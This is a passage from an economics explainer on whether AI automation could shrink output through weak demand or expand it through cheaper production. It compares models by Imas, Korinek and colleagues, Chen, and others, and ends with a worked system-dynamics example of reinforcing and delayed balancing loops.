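In Imas's model, output itself can fall. He begins with a parable that he credits to Tom Cunningham, about an island where 10 owners employ 100 workers to catch fish and pick coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper, and everyone may be better off. When machines take over coconut picking too, the workers have no wages. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, so total demand is 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000.

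The formal version has two groups, workers and owners, who spend different shares of each extra dollar. Everyone also does some baseline spending that doesn't depend on current income. Output *Y* equals total consumption, so

*Y* = *B* + *mY*, which gives *Y* = *B*/(1 − *m*)

where *B* is baseline consumption and *m* is the MPC of the whole economy, an average of the two groups' MPCs weighted by their shares of income. This is the multiplier again, with *m* as the loop gain.

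Imas gives workers an MPC of 0.9 and owners 0.2. With a labour share of 0.60, the average MPC, *m*, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and baseline consumption of 38 supports an output of 38/0.38 = 100. Then AI cuts the labour share to 0.05 and lowers prices by 30%, and *m* falls to 0.235. Baseline consumption rises only to about 40, because people already have most of what they want, so output is 40/0.765, or about 52. The economy shrinks by nearly half because its ordinary spending loop weakens, with the multiplier falling from 2.6 to 1.3.

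Baseline consumption can rise enough to prevent this. Output stays at 100 if *B* rises to 100(1 − *m*).

| Labour share | MPC of the whole economy | Output if baseline consumption is 40 | Rise in baseline consumption (from 38) that keeps output at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 105 | None |
| 0.57 | 0.60 | 100 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 89 | 18% |
| 0.40 | 0.48 | 77 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 61 | 74% |
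| 0.05 | 0.235 | 52 | 101% |

Baseline consumption must rise by about 1.8% for each percentage point that the labour share falls. It must rise by 18% if the share falls to 0.50 and roughly double if it falls to 0.05. The memo's fall in the labour share, from 56% to 46%, would require a rise of about 17% if the economy started with the same two MPCs. These figures depend little on how much owners spend. If their MPC is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the 18% rise becomes 17%, because a higher MPC also means a larger multiplier and a smaller baseline.

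Imas writes that the labour share would have to collapse before output fell, depending on how baseline consumption responds to lower prices. In his example, baseline consumption rises by 5%, which offsets a loss of only 3 points of labour share. If households instead kept spending the same dollar amount on their baseline purchases, a 30% price cut would let them buy 43% more, and output would not fall until the labour share dropped to about 0.37. The forecast therefore depends on how much more people buy when prices fall, and the cost-deflation loop depends on the same response.

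His strongest assumption is that the money owners save drops out of circulation, because investment is zero in this version of the model. The island has the same problem, since nobody there earns a wage by building coconut harvesters.

### The floor under interest rates

When people want to save more, interest rates normally fall, and firms borrow more cheaply and invest the money that households aren't spending. Imas therefore adds investment to the model and asks what happens if interest rates can't fall far enough. One possible reason is the zero lower bound. A central bank has trouble pushing its rate far below zero because people can hold cash at zero interest instead.

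In this version, investment starts at 15% of output, just enough to maintain a capital stock worth three years of output. Consumption is therefore 85 out of an output of 100. With *m* at 0.62, income accounts for 62 of that consumption and the baseline for the other 23. After the labour share falls to 0.05, consumption at an output of 100 would be only 23 + 23.5 = 46.5, so investment would have to exceed half of output to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic. If interest rates have reached their floor and firms invest only enough to maintain the capital they need for their lower sales, investment stays at 15% of output as output shrinks. Output then settles where *Y* = 23 + 0.235*Y* + 0.15*Y*, or about 37. That is lower than the 52 in the simpler model, partly because baseline consumption doesn't rise here and partly because investment falls with sales, which the memo's critics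 said wouldn't happen.

A smaller shock looks much more manageable. At a labour share of 0.50, consumption would be 78 and investment would have to rise from 15% to 22% of output. On a GDP of $28 trillion, the extra 7 points are about $2 trillion a year, three times what Citadel Securities counted as AI investment in 2026. All of that would have to be additional investment. Such an increase is economically possible, and higher spending by households or government would reduce the amount needed.

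Imas thinks that negative growth is unlikely. He expects the labour share to fall gradually and by less than in his example, since people keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence, trust or legal responsibility. Like Flight, he expects people to keep finding new things to want, and AI may supply some of them. New products would also give savers something to invest in. He also expects governments to step in before GDP falls, perhaps by giving every citizen a stake in a national investment fund. He treats the model as a reason to move growth forecasts towards their lower end. His view seems right for the extreme case, though the table suggests that a moderate fall in the labour share could also do harm if investment and baseline purchases were slow to respond.

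Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build a fuller model in which the outcome depends on what the central bank does. The labour share equals the share of tasks that AI can't do. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners value wealth for its own sake and save more of their income as they get richer. If the central bank does nothing, automation lowers consumption, firms expect weak sales and invest less, and output falls even though productivity has risen. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same advance in AI produces a boom in which investment rises first and consumption later. In the medium run, workers consume more than before because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks.

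Full employment is difficult to maintain for two reasons. At first, firms need fewer workers at any given wage, so real wages must fall. Because pay in dollars rarely falls, prices have to rise, and the central bank must accept some inflation. A forecaster who expected AI to lower prices immediately could misread this stage. Later, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate needed for full employment, possibly below zero, and the central bank can't cut its rate that far. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies, which both lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes. They don't claim the slump is the most likely outcome.

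In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Bank of Canada staff Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) model an economy where only one of two sectors adopts AI. They compare AI that makes workers more productive with AI that takes over their tasks, sizing the two shocks to have the same effect on output. In the model, restoring full employment takes an interest-rate cut of 1.48 percentage points when AI makes workers more productive and 3.34 points when it takes over their tasks. A central bank with a rate of 3% would therefore reach zero before it had fully offset the second shock.

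Even the helpful kind of AI causes unemployment at first in this model. Firms pass only part of their lower costs on in prices, so sales grow too little to keep all their newly productive workers busy. The interest rate cut that would save their jobs also raises prices in the sector without AI, which has no spare workers. The two loops run at different speeds, with jobs lost immediately and prices adjusting later. Brault and colleagues let prices and wages adjust fully after the first period, so their result concerns the transition and can't support a forecast of lasting decline.

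### Shrinking through too little saving

An economy can also shrink when people save too little. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes a slow decline that lasts for generations. People in its model live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each, working and saving in the first and living on their savings in the second. Some workers write software that runs machines, while others provide personal services that no machine can, which the paper calls "prayers".

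In one model, the economy first grows and then declines when software starts to last longer. At first programmers are in demand, wages rise, and young people save more. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. Once a chess program is finished, for example, there is little reason to pay anyone to write another. Programmers move into personal services and drive down pay there. Young people with lower wages save less, and because their savings pay for the next generation's buildings and equipment, the capital stock shrinks. This lowers wages again, in a reinforcing loop that does not involve spending.

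Imas reports a simulation in which people save 20% of their income and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from 0 to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8% but ends 4.2% below where it started. The capital stock falls by 65%, wages by 25% and long-run welfare by 16.5%. If people save 85% of their income, the same change in technology raises welfare permanently.

The decline in *Robots Are Us* has nearly the opposite cause from the memo's slump, although Benzell and colleagues' abstract sums it up in similar terms, as supply reducing demand. Imas's economy shrinks because owners save more than firms will invest, while the one in *Robots Are Us* shrinks because people save too little to maintain its capital. A forecaster who finds both mechanisms plausible shouldn't simply add their probabilities, because evidence of high saving makes the first more likely and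 the second less likely. The policies differ too, because money cures a shortage of demand if it goes to people who will spend it and a shortage of capital if it goes to people who will invest it. Imas points out that widely shared ownership of capital might partly address both shortages.

The decline in *Robots Are Us* also takes far too long to matter for a scenario set in 2028, and people would have decades to respond. In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda get a similar result without a separate service sector. More productive robots compete with workers and lower their wages, and after a generation total output can be lower too.

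More automation isn't always worse in these models. In *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), harm is more likely when people save little, when buyers readily switch between goods that machines can make and goods they can't, and when workers depend heavily on ordinary capital. For some parameter values, a small advance in robots makes later generations poorer, while a large one makes them richer. Occhipinti and colleagues proposed the reverse, that light use of AI helps and heavy use harms. Both are theoretical possibilities, so forecasters don't yet have good reason to assume that the effects of early adoption will simply grow.

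### Chen's threshold for explosive displacement

*The AI Layoff Trap* includes reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people, only as part of the fixed number η. In March 2026 Xupeng Chen posted a stress test in which reinstatement competes with displacement year by year. On 1 December Shuchen Meng and Chen replaced it online with a different paper, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), which is about employment data. The March version is still worth examining because it is a rare attempt to calculate the point at which the displacement-demand loop runs out of control.

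In the stress test, AI lowers the labour share each year by taking over tasks. Spending then falls, which cuts firms' profits and speeds up the displacement, a link that *The AI Layoff Trap* lacks. New tasks push the labour share back up, at a rate that has a fixed part and a part that grows less than proportionately with AI's capability. Chen concludes that the labour share settles if annual growth in AI capability stays below a threshold, but that displacement accelerates without limit above it. A stronger effect from new tasks raises the threshold.

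Chen's conclusion is reasonable, but it contradicts the stability condition in the printed proof, which should show when a disturbance dies out. At least one of them must contain an error. It may be a slip in the writing, since faster displacement should make the process less stable and more reinstatement should make it more stable. Until someone corrects the proof, though, a forecaster can't rely on the formula to tell whether an economy is stable.

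Chen's scenarios also fall short of the model's threshold for explosive displacement. Chen runs three, with AI capability growing by 5%, 20% and 40% a year, and uses the last to illustrate explosive displacement, but the values in Chen's parameter table put the threshold at about 44%. The labour share still collapses in the simulations, even at 20% if the government does nothing, so displacement can evidently exceed reinstatement for years without being explosive in the mathematical sense. For a ten-year forecast, the speed of the decline matters more than whether it would eventually level off.

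Several inputs push towards a bad outcome, as they are supposed to in a stress test. Chen sets the MPC of owners at 0.15 but cites evidence for 0.30 to 0.40. If the labour share fell from 56% to 46%, consumption would fall by 7% of GDP with an MPC of 0.15 and by 5% with 0.35. Chen also sets the strength of the feedback from lost spending to match how fast the labour share fell in past periods of rapid automation. But direct replacement of workers could have caused those falls without any feedback, so matching them doesn't show that the feedback exists.

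In the 20% scenario, consumption falls by 5–12%, which Chen compares with the 5% fall in the recession of 2007–09. The recession took six quarters, while the scenario's fall accumulates over ten years, so it would feel more like a lost decade than a crash. The result also depends on policy. Transfers to workers worth 10% of income, starting within six months, keep the labour share above 40%, but with transfers of 3% that start after more than two years, it still falls steeply.

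Chen's calculation of loan defaults is more useful, and it supplies part of the memo's account of mortgages. For a borrower with moderately volatile income equal to 1.5 times their debt payments, the yearly chance of default is 2.1%. It rises to 18% after a permanent 20% cut in income and to 40% after a 30% cut. Each additional 10 points of lost income raises the chance of default by more than the previous 10, so an estimate based on the average loss would understate defaults if the losses fell heavily on a few people. Even so, Chen argues that a mortgage crisis would also require the losses to last and to hit many borrowers together, and borrowers to be unable to renegotiate their loans.

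Chen ran the stress test 2,000 times with randomly drawn inputs to see how much the results depend on them. In the median run, reinstatement offset the displacement. In about 14% of runs, the shortfall in demand exceeded 30%, and Chen compares that share with the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade. The two figures aren't comparable because the crisis rate comes from counting events, while the 14% depends on Chen's model and the ranges Chen chose for its inputs. Widening the range for reinstatement would change the 14% even if no one had learned anything new about the economy.

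## Economic models in which cheaper production expands the economy

Economists who study long-run growth usually use models in which supply determines output. In these models, AI that lets people produce more makes the economy richer almost automatically. The open questions are how much richer, how soon and who gets the money.

In the cost-deflation loop, lower costs bring lower prices or wider margins, which lead to higher incomes and new investment. An economist can derive each of these links or assume it, and a forecaster needs to know which.

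In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030. They work for Anthropic, which sells AI, though the paper presents their own views. Frank Flight makes a looser argument in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an April note to Citadel Securities' institutional clients. He argues that demand for cheaper goods and services is generally elastic, so firms that become more efficient sell more and hire more.

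### Tasks, pay and the price of capital

Korinek and colleagues model the economy as many tasks, such as reviewing contracts, each made up of many instances, such as reviewing one particular contract. Either a person or capital (machines, software and computing) does each instance, whichever costs less. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. For each scenario, they choose how much of people's work AI can affect (*m*), how much of that work people actually do with AI (*d*) and how much AI cuts the cost of the work they do with it (*a*, in logarithms, so 0.45 means a saving of about 36%). They also choose how often AI replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new human tasks appear for each automated task.

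Productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, then rises by about 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*, where 0.6 is the labour share. In the middle scenario the rise is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or roughly 3%.

This total is the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them, but the split between workers and owners depends on which it does. When AI takes over an instance, the whole wage for it moves to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper. Firms also need more capital, and its price rises until enough is supplied. If new machines appeared instantly at the old price, competition would keep the owners' return unchanged and workers would get the entire gain, a 5.5% rise in the average wage in the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume instead that each 1% rise in the price of using capital brings 3% more of it, so the average wage rises by about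 2%.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment arises because pay falls slowly and laid-off workers take time to find new jobs. Each year, pay for cognitive work moves only halfway to the level at which firms would keep everyone, and firms lay off workers in the meantime. Judging by past job changes, a laid-off cognitive worker's search outside cognitive work is only 17% as effective as a search within it. The model uses a lower figure of 8% in the middle scenario and 4% in the most extreme one.

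| Step in the cost-deflation loop | Korinek and colleagues | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| AI lowers the cost of work | Assumed for each scenario | Assumed, with computing costs as a limit |
| Savings reach buyers as lower prices | Assumed, through perfect competition | Assumed |
| Real incomes rise | Derived, with the split between workers and owners | Inferred from past technologies |
| Somebody buys all the extra output | Assumed | Assumed for most goods, argued from data for AI |
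| Owners invest more | Derived from the assumed supply of capital | Argued from spending on AI |
| Investment makes AI better again | Left out, except for a small effect on research | Not modelled |

The table's last row shows that Korinek and colleagues model a chain of effects more than a feedback loop. In their most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher and funds more research, but that research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They call their innovation effects a likely lower bound. Their chosen values of *a* already include any gains from AI improving itself, a process that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models directly.

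### Three scenarios for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
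| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page accompanying the paper, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves and spreads.

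In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, because 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large is almost 60% of the original economy. In general, total pay does not fall if GDP is multiplied by at least the old labour share divided by the new one. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, centres his reading of the paper on this condition. When he extends the scenarios to ten years, workers as a group need a transfer to break even only in the modest scenario.

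Total pay in cognitive jobs falls by 31%, while pay in other jobs rises by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive workers for their loss would cost about 9% of GDP a year, and they know of no precedent for that. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic over ten years, because many jobs can move between occupations without layoffs as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. He concedes that this will not help much by 2030.

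### Scarce capital and slow pay cuts

The assumption that capital responds threefold to its price has little evidence behind it, so Korinek and colleagues test others. In the extreme scenario they get these results:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its price | GDP | Average wage | Return on capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| 3% (their main case) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
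| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 7.5% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

The economy grows strongly in every row, but the average wage rises in some rows and falls in others. In the first row, total labour income is about 17% lower than without AI. Workers can also do badly when AI is less advanced. When Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's disruption and the scarcest capital, GDP ends 7.2% higher, and protecting cognitive workers' income would use up 84% of the gain.

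Their other test varies how fast cognitive pay adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, it falls by 42% in the extreme scenario, and overall unemployment is only 3.1%. If it closes only a tenth of the gap each year, it ends slightly higher than without AI, and unemployment is 15.2%. GDP is 36.6% higher in the first case and 29.2% higher in the second. Unemployment differs by about 12 points between the two cases, though the economy booms in both, so in this model forecasters can infer little about growth from unemployment alone.

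### Similar unemployment, opposite growth

In CitriniResearch's memo, US unemployment is 10.2% in June 2028 and the economy has been in recession for a year. Unemployment is higher in the extreme scenario, at 11.9%, but the economy is growing by 15% a year. The labour share also falls further in that scenario, by 15 points compared with 10 in the memo.

Korinek and colleagues rule out the memo's slump by assumption. They write that their model "cannot generate the negative feedback in which disruption depresses demand", meaning a reinforcing loop with bad results. They also leave out business cycles and financial disruption. Layoffs in the model lower output only because people without jobs produce nothing. The 15% growth rate is therefore not evidence that spending would hold up.

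Different assumptions about income explain most of the difference between the two scenarios. Suppose GDP without AI is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. In the extreme scenario, workers still get about 60, but owners get about 72. Korinek and colleagues don't say how much of this owners consume, because given how they treat capital there is "no need to specify the split between consumption and investment". Owners spend all of it on one or the other. In the memo, labour income falls and part of the money that firms save goes unspent.

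A rough calculation gives the size of the gap. Suppose workers spend 90% of their income and owners 40%, as in earlier examples. Without AI, that accounts for 70 of the 100, and other spending, such as investment and government purchases, accounts for 30. If the labour share then falls to 45.2%, output depends on other spending as follows:

| Other spending | Output that people buy |
|---|---|
| 30 (no change) | 80 |
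| 37 | 99 |
| 49.5 | 132 |

With the same fall in the labour share, the economy can shrink by a fifth or grow by a third. Other spending has to rise by about 7 points of GDP to prevent a slump, and by almost 20 points to buy everything produced in the extreme scenario. If GDP without AI is about $33.5 trillion in 2030, the larger increase is roughly $6.5 trillion a year, ten times what Citadel Securities counted as AI investment in 2026. In the memo's example, a firm quadruples its spending on AI, but the increase equals only half of the pay it cuts.

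The extreme scenario involves far more investment than $6.5 trillion a year. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model normally equals about three and a half years of output, so the addition equals almost two years of GDP, or about $66 trillion. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take an average of $19 trillion a year, more than half of GDP, on top of ordinary investment. Households would have to consume far less, or foreigners lend enormous sums. Korinek and colleagues allow for finance from abroad and concede that their capital response is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. The extreme scenario is therefore more likely to run short of savings than of demand. Forecasters who doubt that anyone could build so much so quickly should expect slower growth and lower wages, as in the first row of the capital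 table.

If unemployment rises, pay outside cognitive work and returns on investment could help forecasters tell these futures apart. In the memo, displaced professionals take service jobs and push down pay there, and the yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%. In the extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive work rises by a third and the return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%. Pay is probably the better signal, because investors buying safe bonds in a panic can push yields down even while AI investments earn a lot. But it is imperfect, because pay outside cognitive work rises so much in the model partly because displaced workers find it hard to switch.

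### When cheaper goods stop selling

Flight's case for jobs rests on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI doubles what a software engineer can do and halves the price of software, the amount of software sold must at least double to keep all the engineers employed. Firms would need about 15% more engineers if the price elasticity of demand were 1.2, and about 29% fewer if it were 0.5.

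Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 for every task, so when AI helps cognitive workers, firms need fewer of them. But most of the fall in cognitive employment in their scenarios comes from AI taking over tasks outright, and would happen even at an elasticity of 1. Total output still grows because buyers spend what they save on something else. Weak demand for one product reduces employment in that line of work without limiting the whole economy. Demand would limit overall growth only if people wanted little more of anything, as the owners do on Imas's island, and Korinek and colleagues exclude that by assuming that all output sells. Some of their reviewers doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all.

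The best price data cover AI itself. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1 and saw limited scope for a Jevons effect. Flight (2026) is more optimistic in *Elastic Expectations*, an August note. Token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June, while July spending on AI per employee rose 49% among the top 1% of firms by that measure and 9% at the median firm. Flight sees the increase as a sign of elastic demand but warns that the data are thin.

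According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), paid use rose 79% in November from the month before while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%. If the lower price caused all the extra use, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.2. The true figure is probably lower, since better models and new customers also raise use. At an elasticity close to 1, cheaper AI brings suppliers hardly any more revenue, so funding for the investment step of the loop has to come from new uses or lenders.

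### Work that AI cannot speed up

Some work, such as nursing and construction, gains little from AI that handles only cognitive tasks. Economists call such work a weak link when the rest of the economy depends on it. In Korinek and colleagues' model, spending shifts towards weak links as everything else gets cheaper, so further progress in AI affects a shrinking share of the economy.

The model therefore has a ceiling on productivity. Before AI, capital accounts for 0.4 of costs and non-cognitive workers for about 0.226. Even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, productivity would rise by at most a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.226)², or about 2.6, though more capital could still raise output. The square comes from the assumed elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Published estimates of that elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, and if it were above 1, the model would have no such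 ceiling.

Weak links matter much less by 2030, when they reduce the extreme scenario's productivity gain from about 15% to about 13%. Zhao Ying (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a September discussion in which the Harvard economist Jason Furman said weak links may prevent explosive growth. Furman still thought an extra 1.8 percentage points of annual productivity growth, which Anthropic's Peter McCrory considers possible with current models, would be enough to make governments and central banks rethink their forecasts.

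Slow sectors also support demand, because much of the gain from cheap cognitive work goes to people in other jobs, who probably spend most of it. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics, which would raise the ceiling but take away this income.

### The price of computing as a brake

Citadel Securities' reply to the memo described the rising price of computing as a brake on displacement. In his April note, Flight argues that this effect gets stronger as AI takes on longer jobs, because a model repeatedly rereads everything it has done so far. If it rereads all earlier steps at each new one, 10 steps take 55 units of computing (1 + 2 + … + 10) and 20 steps take 210, almost four times as much. He cites a remark by Uber's chief technology officer, reported on 14 April, that the company had already exceeded its AI budget, which Flight calculates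 meant spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. The example suggests that AI work costs more than managers expected, but also that they wanted a lot of it.

The strength of the brake depends on how much cheaper AI is than a worker. AI does a task for about 74% of a worker's cost in the modest scenario and 45% in the extreme one, so automating would no longer save money if AI's cost rose by 35% in the first case or 120% in the second. In the memo, the AI agent's price would have to rise 75-fold for the same to happen, as calculated earlier. The memo describes a loop with no brake partly because its author chose such a low price.

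Data on computing prices are mixed. Firms can pay hourly rent for the specialised chips (GPUs) that run AI models. In August, Flight put the rent of one recent Nvidia chip, the B200, at around $6.17 an hour. By 28 November it had risen 54% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the whole cost of AI rose that much, automation would stop being cost-effective in the modest scenario but not in the extreme one. These prices are uncertain, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that two measures of rent for an older chip differed by 29% in October. Supply can also exceed demand, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes such an episode.

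Most firms buy tokens instead of renting chips, and the price of tokens has fallen steeply. In a later version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Prices for the best models have not fallen steadily, because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. Difficult professional work probably needs the expensive models, so the brake may be strongest where the memo predicts the most layoffs.

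Token prices can fall while chip rents rise if software gets more out of each chip, customers switch to cheaper models, or sellers accept losses. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that many providers sell below the cost of running their models to win customers. If this explains much of the fall in prices, the brake on expansion could arrive late and suddenly, when the discounts end and firms have already reorganised around cheap AI.

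Flight's two notes are hard to combine into a single forecast. In April he expected expensive computing to protect jobs, but by August he was counting on cheap AI to support investment. Cheaper tokens strengthen the cost-deflation loop, but they also strengthen the displacement loop by making it cheaper to replace workers. Rising chip rents slow both loops until suppliers build more capacity, which Korinek and colleagues expect to take a year or two. Spending on data centres therefore comes before much of the displacement they make possible, and demand would be most at risk if construction slowed just as the new capacity came into use.

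## Simulating both loops with system dynamics

Many of the economic models described so far assume in advance whether anyone will buy the extra output that AI makes possible. A simulation can instead run the displacement-demand loop and the cost-deflation loop together and show when the effects of each arrive. Analysts often do this with system dynamics. Jay Forrester, an engineer who had worked on wartime control systems and led one of the first digital computer projects, developed the method at MIT in the 1950s to help managers understand industrial processes such as inventory control.

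### Stocks, flows and equations

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of unemployed people. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock, such as layoffs or hires per month. Suppose a region has 100,000 unemployed people, employers lay off 20,000 workers a month, and a fifth of the unemployed find work each month. The two flows match, so unemployment stays constant. If AI raises layoffs to 30,000 a month, unemployment climbs to 110,000 after one month, 118,000 after two and 124,400 after three. It eventually levels off at 150,000 because of a balancing loop, in which a larger pool of job seekers means more people find jobs each month.

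Layoffs jumped in a single month, but the stock of unemployed workers takes about a year to get most of the way to its new level. The result also depends heavily on the job-finding rate. If AI cuts that rate from 20% to 15% a month, unemployment levels off at 200,000.

A modeller usually starts with a causal loop diagram, which joins variables with arrows and gives each arrow a plus or minus sign. The modeller then turns the variables into stocks and flows, writes an equation for each flow, and chooses numbers for the equations. These numbers come from official statistics, interviews or the modeller's own judgement. When nobody knows the formula that connects two variables, modellers often draw a curve through a few plausible points. A computer then runs the model forward in small time steps. Finally, the modeller does sensitivity runs, which repeat the simulation with different numbers to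 see which ones change the outcome.

### A slump followed by delayed relief

A single equation is enough to show how gain and delay work together:

*y*(*t*) = *g* × *y*(*t* − 1) − 1 + relief

Here *y*(*t*) is how far total spending in quarter *t* is above or below normal, measured in units of the spending that layoffs directly remove each quarter. The loop gain *g* is the share of last quarter's shortfall that carries into this quarter. Relief is the extra spending from lower prices and new investment, the useful part of the cost-deflation loop. It starts four quarters after the layoffs and adds 1.2 units a quarter, slightly more than the layoffs remove.

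| Quarter | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 4 (last without relief) | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| 5 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 7 | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| 8 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| 14 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Long run | +0.4 | +2.0 |

Spending is back above normal by the third quarter of relief with the weaker loop, but takes ten quarters with the stronger one. Both economies end up better off than they started. The one with the deeper slump gains more, because a strong loop multiplies the net benefit of 0.2 just as it multiplied the original loss. If one unit is 0.5% of GDP, spending falls to 0.9% below normal in the mild case and 1.7% below in the severe one, and the long-run gains are 0.2% and 1%.

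A forecaster who has to name a date would give different answers for these two economies. Two years after the layoffs begin, spending is above normal in the mild case and well below it in the severe one, although the layoffs and the relief are identical. The slump reduces total spending by 7 units in the mild case and 21 in the severe one. Later gains make up for these losses after about six and eight years, respectively.

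Sensitivity runs show how much the delay matters:

| Quarters before relief starts | Lowest point, *g* = 0.5 | Quarters of relief needed, *g* = 0.5 | Lowest point, *g* = 0.9 | Quarters of relief needed, *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | 3 | −1.9 | 7 |
| 4 | −1.9 | 3 | −3.4 | 10 |
| 8 | −2.0 | 3 | −5.7 | 13 |

When the gain is 0.5, a second year of waiting for price cuts and investment hardly deepens the slump, because the loop has had nearly all its effect by then. At 0.9 the slump is still deepening quickly after a year. Forecasters therefore need a precise estimate of when price cuts and investment arrive only if they think the gain is high.

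The size of the relief matters even more in the long run. With a gain of 0.9, recovery takes 15 quarters if relief is 1.1 instead of 1.2. If relief is 1.0, spending slowly approaches normal but never rises above it, and if relief is 0.9, spending settles permanently one unit below normal.

### Which loop drives behaviour

Loop dominance means that one loop, or a set of loops, accounts for most of a system's behavior at a particular time. The dominant loop can change as the system changes. In the epidemic model described in *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025), people move between three stocks: susceptible, infected and recovered. At first, a reinforcing contagion loop dominates because infected people infect others. Later, a balancing loop dominates because fewer susceptible people remain. Early case counts therefore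 provide little information about when an epidemic will peak.

The simplest way to find the dominant loop is to switch loops off one at a time and rerun the model. David Ford formalised this test in 1999. If switching a loop off changes the shape of a variable's path, for example from accelerating to levelling off, that loop was dominant. In the worked example, setting *g* to zero switches off the spending loop. Spending then stays at −1 for four quarters and at +0.2 afterwards. With a gain of 0.9, the loop therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 3.4 units lost at the lowest point, but also for 1.8 of the 2 units gained in the long run. With the spending loop on but no relief, spending falls towards −10.

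Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, propose a method that needs only one simulation run. For each link, they calculate how much the cause alone would have changed the effect, then divide that by the effect's total change to get a link score. Multiplying the link scores around a loop gives the loop's score. They call a loop or set of loops dominant if it explains at least half of the change in all the model's stocks over the period.

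The two approaches can give different impressions. With *g* at 0.9, spending in the worked example rises by 0.54 in the first quarter of relief. The deepening slump alone would have lowered it by 0.66 and relief alone would have raised it by 1.2, so relief accounts for about two-thirds of the combined size of the two effects. From the next quarter on, relief is constant and scores zero, so the scores attribute the whole recovery to the spending loop. Yet spending would fall again if relief stopped. Schoenberg and colleagues acknowledge that quantities that don't change can still matter. Switching something off shows what would happen without it, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

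These scores also can't show which loop is dominant when a model is in equilibrium, according to *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020). They therefore couldn't show what was keeping an economy in a stable slump, even though people would badly want to know.

### What the simple model leaves out

The worked example treats relief as a fixed amount, but firms normally invest less when sales are poor. In a fuller model, relief would depend on spending and would be smallest in the deepest slump. The example also assumes that the layoffs remove the same amount every quarter, although adoption could speed up, and that displaced workers never find new jobs, although many would.

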